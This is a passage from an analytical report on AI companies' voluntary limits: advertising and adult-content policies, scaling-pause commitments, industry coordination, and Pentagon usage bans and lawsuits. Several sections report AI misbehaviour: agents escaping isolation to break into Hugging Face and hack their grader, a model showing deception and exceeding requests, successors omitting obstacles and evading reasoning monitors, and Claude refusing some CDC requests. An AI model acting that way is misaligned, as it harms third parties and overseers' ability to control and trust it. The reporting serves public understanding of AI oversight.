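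xAI's example may have done more to stop the plan than to start it. Grok had generated illegal sexual images of children, which alarmed OpenAI's investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). When a rival drops a limit and causes a scandal, other companies can see the cost of following before they pay it themselves. OpenAI still had no launch date in September, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

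For teenagers, OpenAI went further in August 2026, introducing a version of ChatGPT that is not allowed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). But when Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested the safeguards, they did not work as promised (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version shows OpenAI could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to because the harms are profitable. This argument is too hasty, because many adults want a warmer chatbot and have a better claim than children to decide for themselves. It is more persuasive about adults prone to delusions, who may be unable to see how the chatbot's flattery affects them.

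The large companies' refusals have not removed companion chatbots from the market. Axios reports that about one in five American adults has used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner, and quotes a forecast that smaller, more entrepreneurial companies will take the business that OpenAI and its large competitors decline. This substitution may leave users worse protected, because a small company has less reputation to lose and fewer staff to notice problems.

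### When a limit suits the business

Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. Suppose a company with that model had revenue of $10 billion a year and 50 million free users. Advertising at OpenAI's current rate would add about $50 million, or 0.5%, to its revenue. The company could easily lose more than that if ads made a few large clients doubt its chatbot's advice. OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom don't pay, so it would give up at least $1 billion a year by refusing ads, and perhaps many times that later. Constellation Research read Anthropic's promise not to run ads as a sign that the two companies' strategies were diverging.

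A promise that costs so little is weak evidence of restraint. The same is true of Microsoft's refusal to offer erotica, and of OpenAI's refusal once its investors had decided the market was too small. However, Anthropic's promise costs little partly because the company had already chosen to concentrate on businesses. Refusing ads also makes it harder to offer a generous free service to hundreds of millions of people, so the company gives up users as well as revenue, and people who can't afford a subscription get less. Anthropic acknowledges the trade-off and says it may offer cheaper subscriptions where there is demand.

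A company's motive for a limit matters less to users than whether the limit will last, and a limit that fits the business has a good chance of lasting. Business clients who want impartial advice give Anthropic a continuing reason to keep its promise, whereas OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent now conflicts with part of its income. Anthropic's promise would better test its restraint if Claude gained a free audience as large as ChatGPT's, or if business revenue stopped covering the cost of new models, because Anthropic would then face much the same choice that OpenAI did in January 2026.

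## AI companies' promises to pause at danger thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards to match. Keeping that promise could have cost it far more than refusing advertisements, which costs it little. A company that stops at that point while its rivals continue has nothing new to sell, and its customers, investors and researchers may all leave. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Six months later OpenAI, which had made a similar promise, paused part of its training.

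### How the promise works

A company that makes such a promise commits itself to a sequence of steps:

1. It picks a dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it.
2. It decides in advance which safeguards a model above the threshold needs. Some block misuse, for example by filtering requests and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any filter.
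3. It tests new models against the threshold.
4. If a model crosses the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company stops training or releasing it until they are.

The trigger is what the model can do, not what rivals do, so a company can make such a promise unilaterally.

Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, and at first grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In 2023, Anthropic left Level 4 and above largely undefined because models that dangerous were several generations away.

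Until a model nears a danger threshold, a company that has promised to pause pays for little more than testing. It must then pay for safeguards, or lose sales if they are late. Anthropic began using its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what Anthropic (2026) describes as a reasonable cost to the company. The promise was therefore fairly cheap to keep for more than two years, so its survival over that period is weak evidence that it could withstand competition.

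Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and they credit these frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is a race to the top of a sort, although publishing a framework is much easier than obeying it when it requires a pause.

### The escape clause and version 3.0

The promise always had an exception for what rivals did, and Anthropic widened it before dropping the pause altogether.

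| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If safeguards are not ready** | Pause | Pause | No promise to pause |
| **When rivals' conduct matters** | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe | When a rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only if others do or if it has a clear lead |

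The first exception covered a situation that might never arise, but ordinary competition could trigger the second, which applied if a rival had a comparable model and weaker safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would also press the US government to act. But the exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the pause was binding. According to Williams and Freund, some of them later complained that Anthropic had let the promise look firmer than it was, and trusted its new commitments less as a result.

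In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still commits unilaterally to the level 3 protections. It will also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. The more demanding measures became recommendations for the industry, including a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, and security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights.

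Anthropic also raised one of the thresholds. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to argue in writing that the risks were acceptable. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one, which is much further off, and Anthropic no longer has to make that written argument when a model crosses it. A company can loosen a limit this way while keeping every safeguard it already has.

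Since the old policy had an escape clause, both versions allowed Anthropic to match its rivals, but the new one starts from weaker safeguards. If two companies both follow the old rule, keeping strong safeguards unless the other lacks them, neither gives the other a reason to weaken them, and the safeguards last. If both follow the new rule, each starts with weaker safeguards and waits for the other to improve, so neither adopts strong ones. Anthropic has partly guarded against this by promising a significant effort to match any rival that adopts more effective safeguards, if it can do so at a similar cost, but that promise still depends on a rival acting first.

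### How far competition explains the change

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. The US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher safeguards were probably impossible for any company to implement alone, and the research organization RAND describes its top standard for protecting weights as "currently not possible".

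A company without rivals would also have had trouble interpreting its tests and could not have met RAND's standard, but it could have waited. Anthropic's main argument, as Williams and Freund summarize it, is that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument depends on competition, but it also rests on a forecast. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, and it does not claim that its existing safeguards lost it customers. It abandoned its commitment because it expected rivals to displace it. The forecast may be right, but nobody can check it, because the pause that would have tested it never happened.

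Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought expensive safeguards or a pause. This also gave Anthropic a reason to convince itself that the evidence was inconclusive. It would have had that reason even without a rival, as long as a pause cost money.

Using the escape clause would have created another problem, because Anthropic would have been tempted to argue from marginal risk, the danger its model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose five companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that the other four account for most of the danger, even though together they add five points. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, must both approve any Risk Report that relies partly on such an argument to justify going ahead.

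Williams and Freund, who published their assessment with the research organization GovAI but speak for themselves, began with a rather negative view of the new policy and became more positive. They thought Anthropic was already unlikely to pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expect the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, because a pause would have alarmed the public and governments in a way that a report won't, and because Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They add that a company that believes only collective action can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

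They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Some of those frameworks already made exceptions for rivals' behaviour. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risk had changed and then announce the adjustment. By early 2026, all three companies had said they might consider rivals' safeguards when setting their own.

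### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development when a model reached the "Critical" level of danger, to work out further safeguards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's upcoming model, Astra, approached that level in cybersecurity.

OpenAI had also just had an accident. During an internal test of hacking ability, a group of its AI agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attack as an attempt to score higher on the test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

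On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work on Astra, possibly the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. When OpenAI gave more detail on 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Because the break-in and the evidence came within weeks of each other, nobody outside the company can tell whether the framework alone would have led to a pause.

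Most of what OpenAI gave up was time and computing power:

| Measure | Cost to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Pause in training models for release | About two weeks |
| Hold on its largest planned training run | Still in force on 18 August |
| Pause in Astra and cybersecurity research | Many projects stopped until they met tougher security rules |
| Closer monitoring of its most capable models | About 20% more computing |
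| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September | A release planned for October |

The training was reinforcement learning, the reward-based method described in the previous section. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that the largest run "remains on hold" while the company trains and tests at a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the number of paused research projects as significant.

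The monitoring may matter more than the two weeks, because it continues. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, explains that software samples the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing a training run needs, a fixed budget covers about 17% less training. A company whose computing budget doubles every year would then be about three months behind where it would otherwise be. That delay stays constant, so it is a much milder handicap than a limit that slows growth every year, but three months is a long time in a market where rivals release new models several times a year.

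Anthropic did not follow. It said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which adds that neither company was stopping. Anthropic may have been right about its guardrails, though it had had incidents of its own, less severe than OpenAI's. OpenAI could not count on its main rival to slow down too, and it accepted the expense of pausing anyway. This is some of the best evidence that a frontier company can sometimes restrain itself despite competition. It is weaker than it looks, because a second break-in could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so the net cost of pausing was lower than the computing bill.

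### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the danger level. Its *Path to Astra* reports that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Four weeks later the company scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

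After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat that kind of behaviour as a reason to block a release, and it later blocked the release of GPT-6.1. But the decision also protected the product, because a business would not want a deceptive AI agent handling its files.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for GPT-6.1's successor, appeared on 17 November, about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet.

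The new models behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, a fault related to, but milder than, the one that had caused GPT-6.1 to fail. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting these results openly but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they mattered most.

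So OpenAI did roughly what its framework required. It reached the threshold, stopped some of its work, added safeguards and carried on. It kept the limit only if those safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI judges that itself. It is also rewriting the framework, which it says no longer fits its systems. Anthropic likewise revised its policy as it approached its thresholds. Either company may have learned something it could not have known in 2023, but rivals and the public can place little trust in a rule that a company rewrites whenever it starts to restrict the company's work.

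### The turn to coordination

While OpenAI was dealing with the break-in, employees across the industry asked for outside help. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July, they wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. More than 1,200 people signed it (Fortune, 2026), including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

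*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival required coordination. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved.

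Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in an earlier essay. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the transparency laws and chip export controls his company had supported were not enough. On 12 September, he called for a slowdown.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. And the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, even trying to hack the software that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels, if companies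 spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
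3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which lets outsiders watch its work but does not slow it. The second step, the slowdown, depends on rivals. In February, Anthropic had likewise separated its own promises from its recommendations for the industry.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, both responded favourably. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI adviser until March, told the companies to go ahead without help. He argued that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected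 their request to relax antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed a system of government approval for new models, arguing that product liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies.

Liability works best when a victim can show who caused the harm and the company responsible can pay. Hugging Face could identify its attacker. But a company facing damages of hundreds of billions of dollars might go bankrupt before paying them, so the threat of having to pay in full can't deter it. Sacks's challenge works better as a question about the companies' sincerity. Competition law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, and OpenAI had just done so for a few weeks.

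On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create board committees to review the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against unintended access to computer systems and a planned 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

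These measures check how carefully a company works but don't limit how fast it goes. Some companies were already taking them. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". In Mohseni's model, such self-policing collapsed once cheats became common. The independent auditors are a better safeguard against such a collapse, but the companies choose them as partners, and the accord relies on the companies to act on the auditors' findings. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law.

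OpenAI has since set out proposals for cybersecurity in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and said that concrete proposals for pacing would follow soon. The pacing proposals would combine collective action among the companies with government measures that change incentives. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the following month.

### Whether common rules serve the leaders

Several critics see the call for coordination as a bid for advantage. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", although they accept that the companies can hold safety talks under a suitable structure. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company was preparing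 to go public and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters.

How much a slowdown helps the leading company depends on its design. A cap on every company's rate of progress keeps the leader ahead, and investors can count on that lead. Under a cap on ability, the leader has to wait at the limit while the others catch up. Amodei's second step mentions limits on the rate of progress, which favour Anthropic more. But a leader that could pull further ahead also gives up more by slowing down than a company in third place does, which may be partly why Altman and Musk welcomed the proposal.

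Safety rules can also protect large companies from small ones. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting companies that don't build frontier models would remove most of this advantage, and Amodei's first step exempts them.

This criticism does not show that the danger is invented. A rule can enrich its sponsor and still be worth having, as when carmakers lobby for safety standards their own cars already meet. The criticism is a stronger argument against letting the companies write and enforce the rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Once the shares are on the market, the company's directors will also answer to shareholders who never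 agreed to the original promise.

### A dilemma or a problem of trust

The companies may be in an assurance game, in which trust would be enough to sustain restraint, rather than the prisoner's dilemma Axios described. A chief executive would call for common rules in either game, because in both every company prefers shared restraint to a shared race. The games differ in how well a company does by racing while the others hold back.

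Whether a company gains by breaking away while others hold back depends largely on how dangerous its own rushed model would be. In the first section's lender example, shared restraint is worth 4 to each side and breaking away alone is worth 5. Suppose a company that breaks away also risks causing a catastrophe that leaves it with 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, breaking away alone is worth 4.75 on average, which is more than restraint, and the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is 30%, breaking away is worth 3.5, which is less than restraint, and they are in an assurance game. The two options are worth the same at 20%. Amodei and Sacks therefore disagree about the game partly because they disagree about the risk, and two companies with different estimates could be playing different games against each other.

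The companies' written statements fit the assurance game better than their actions do. Anthropic says it will adopt stronger safeguards if others do, and Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage. But when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic declined to slow down too. This was a poor test, because OpenAI's pause was short and partial and Anthropic believed its own models were safer. So far no frontier company has faced a rival that had clearly and verifiably stopped.

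The remedy depends on which game the companies are playing. Outside evaluators may be enough in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma they can only report the cheating. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors matter because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. Penalties would help in both games, so a government unsure which one it faces has good reason to include them.

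Five of the companies that signed the White House accord develop AI models, so each has four rivals among the signatories. If the payoffs match those in the earlier assurance game and restraint is worthwhile only when all five comply, each company must be about 93% sure that each rival will comply. An accord that is only "morally binding" is unlikely to produce that much confidence.

### How far China changes the answer

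A Chinese developer outside the agreement would make the requirement stricter. A US company that was certain its four American rivals would pause would also need to be 75% sure that the Chinese developer would. Before his September essay, Amodei wrote that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise. On that assumption, the American companies would all race, however much they trusted each other.

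But restraint by some developers can be useful even if others refuse, as long as those who hold back are ahead. Suppose US companies lead Chinese ones by eight months and slow down to two thirds of their usual pace, while the Chinese companies continue at full speed. Each year the US companies make eight months' worth of progress and lose four months of their lead. After two years the lead is gone, and the slowdown has given them eight extra months, the same length as their original lead. Slowing down more sharply would use up the lead sooner without gaining more time.

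An agreement among US companies alone can therefore delay dangerous models by no more than the length of their lead, unless they are willing to fall behind. To get the extra year or two that Amodei wants, they would need a lead that long or something that also slowed Chinese developers. Export controls on chips might do that, and so might the American slowdown itself, if Chinese companies learn partly by copying American models and would have less to copy. For a longer delay, the American companies would need an agreement with China that both sides could verify, which is Amodei's third step and the one he is least confident about.

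## AI suppliers' bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons

Some AI companies have banned certain military uses of their products. Google and OpenAI each dropped such a ban without any public demand from the military. In 2026 Anthropic kept two bans that the Pentagon had told it to remove, and the Pentagon replaced the company with its rivals.

### The bans Google and OpenAI dropped

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google's management could change the list at any time, and deleted it in February 2025.

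Demis Hassabis and James Manyika of Google explained the company's decision to drop the ban by citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", in which they thought democracies should lead. They were describing rivalry between countries, and did not claim that Google had lost customers because of the ban. In 2022, with the ban in force, Google had won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Commercial rivals may still have mattered, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to US defence work by the end of 2024. But the employee pressure that led to the ban had also weakened. Staff had forced Google out of Maven in 2018, but when employees protested in 2024 against a cloud contract with Israel's government, Google fired about 50 of them.

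OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on developing weapons. It said there were "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with a Pentagon research agency. Competition explains little of this decision, because OpenAI acted before its main rivals. Google's ban was still in force, and Anthropic had not yet announced any defence business. OpenAI more likely wanted a new customer and good relations with the government. In June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

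One company moved first and the others followed within about a year, which looks like the start of a race to the bottom. However, the same customer was courting all of them, so they might have moved in much the same order without watching each other.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without meaningful human control. Both bans were in place when the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work, and when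 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company in July 2025. The bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. For example, officials can buy commercial records of people's movements. No agency has the staff to read millions of them, but a model could turn them into a profile of each person.

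In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company's concerns were understandable, but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

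Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to the armed forces or essential to them. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the supply-chain risk label is a defence against foreign spies, terrorists and saboteurs, and the government had never before used it against an American company in this way.

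Amodei refused on 26 February, the same month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here", but the two sides never reached an agreement.

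### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, which sounded like the terms the Pentagon had just rejected. But the contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes, and it restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. OpenAI said the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules in force at signing, even if those rules later changed. OpenAI would also run the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safety software.

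Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that soon leaked. Anthropic's terms had prohibited some legal uses, while OpenAI's mostly restated the law and added technical checks. After public criticism, OpenAI amended the contract to say that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the company's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude across its classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. On 10 September, Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the classified work had moved. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether by early October, according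 to a BBC story that 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, summarized for Korean readers. It had planned to finish by the end of August, but Claude was built into too many systems.

One of those systems was the Maven Smart System, a data platform run by the software company Palantir. Maven used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. It has continued despite two suppliers' limits. Google left in 2018, and others took over its work. When Anthropic would not change its terms in 2026, the Pentagon turned to other models.

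### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of them, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in California.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Result** | For Anthropic | Against Anthropic, 2–1 |
| **Law** | Section 3252, first enacted in the 2011 defence act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
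| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Conduct the law covers** | Sabotage and other covert subversion | Manipulating a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| **Why the Pentagon acted** | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that a company is not a saboteur for openly insisting on its terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped safeguards in the law. Nothing in the record showed that he had considered milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, instead of the intelligence official the regulations specify. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

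The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under the broader law, the court said, the question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Lin had also considered updates, but noted that many suppliers could tamper with an update and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

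The courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile than their readings of the two laws. Lin relied on a memo in which the Pentagon complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and ruled that the government had punished the company for its speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The findings may differ partly because Lin was also judging posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology.

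Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, read the 2018 law as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.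 Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

### The case for the Pentagon

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the chief executive of a software company. If every supplier of maps, satellites and software reserved the right to forbid some lawful operations, commanders would have to plan around what dozens of firms might forbid. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Thayer, who filed a brief on the Pentagon's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier takes on critical work and keeps control over how the military may lawfully use the product.

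A restriction could also stop an AI model from working when soldiers need it in combat. The D.C. Circuit majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern has some basis, since in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A commander with minutes to respond to an attack also can't wait for a supplier's permission. Michael told the California court that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them to get an exception to one of the bans.

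The two bans were only written terms, so they couldn't have shut anything down during an operation. Unexpected refusals come from training, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. A rival's model could also refuse unexpectedly, whether or not its contract included a clause about lawful use.

The democratic argument is stronger, but it mainly supports the Pentagon's right to change supplier. Anthropic never disputed that right, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The argument gives much less support to Hegseth's attempt to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. It also applies to Congress, which voters elect too. Congress could write both bans into law, and the Pentagon would then have to observe them whichever supplier it used.

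### The uses Anthropic allowed

Other critics think Anthropic refused too little. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), which draws on contracts that The Intercept sued to obtain, describes an "intimate relationship" between the military and all four companies, including Anthropic. The ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. But Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

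The ban on autonomous weapons also allows software that recommends targets, as long as a person approves them. If a system proposed 600 targets in a ten-hour shift, the officer would have one minute for each, and evidence on people who supervise AI agents suggests that the officer would approve many of them with little thought. States' rules on autonomous weapons have the same problem.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is partly temporary. In his public refusal, Amodei said that some uses were beyond what "today's technology can safely and reliably do", which implies that a more reliable model might be acceptable. The company's objection to domestic surveillance is more durable because it considers this surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, which a more accurate model would make worse.

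### What the refusal cost and what it gained

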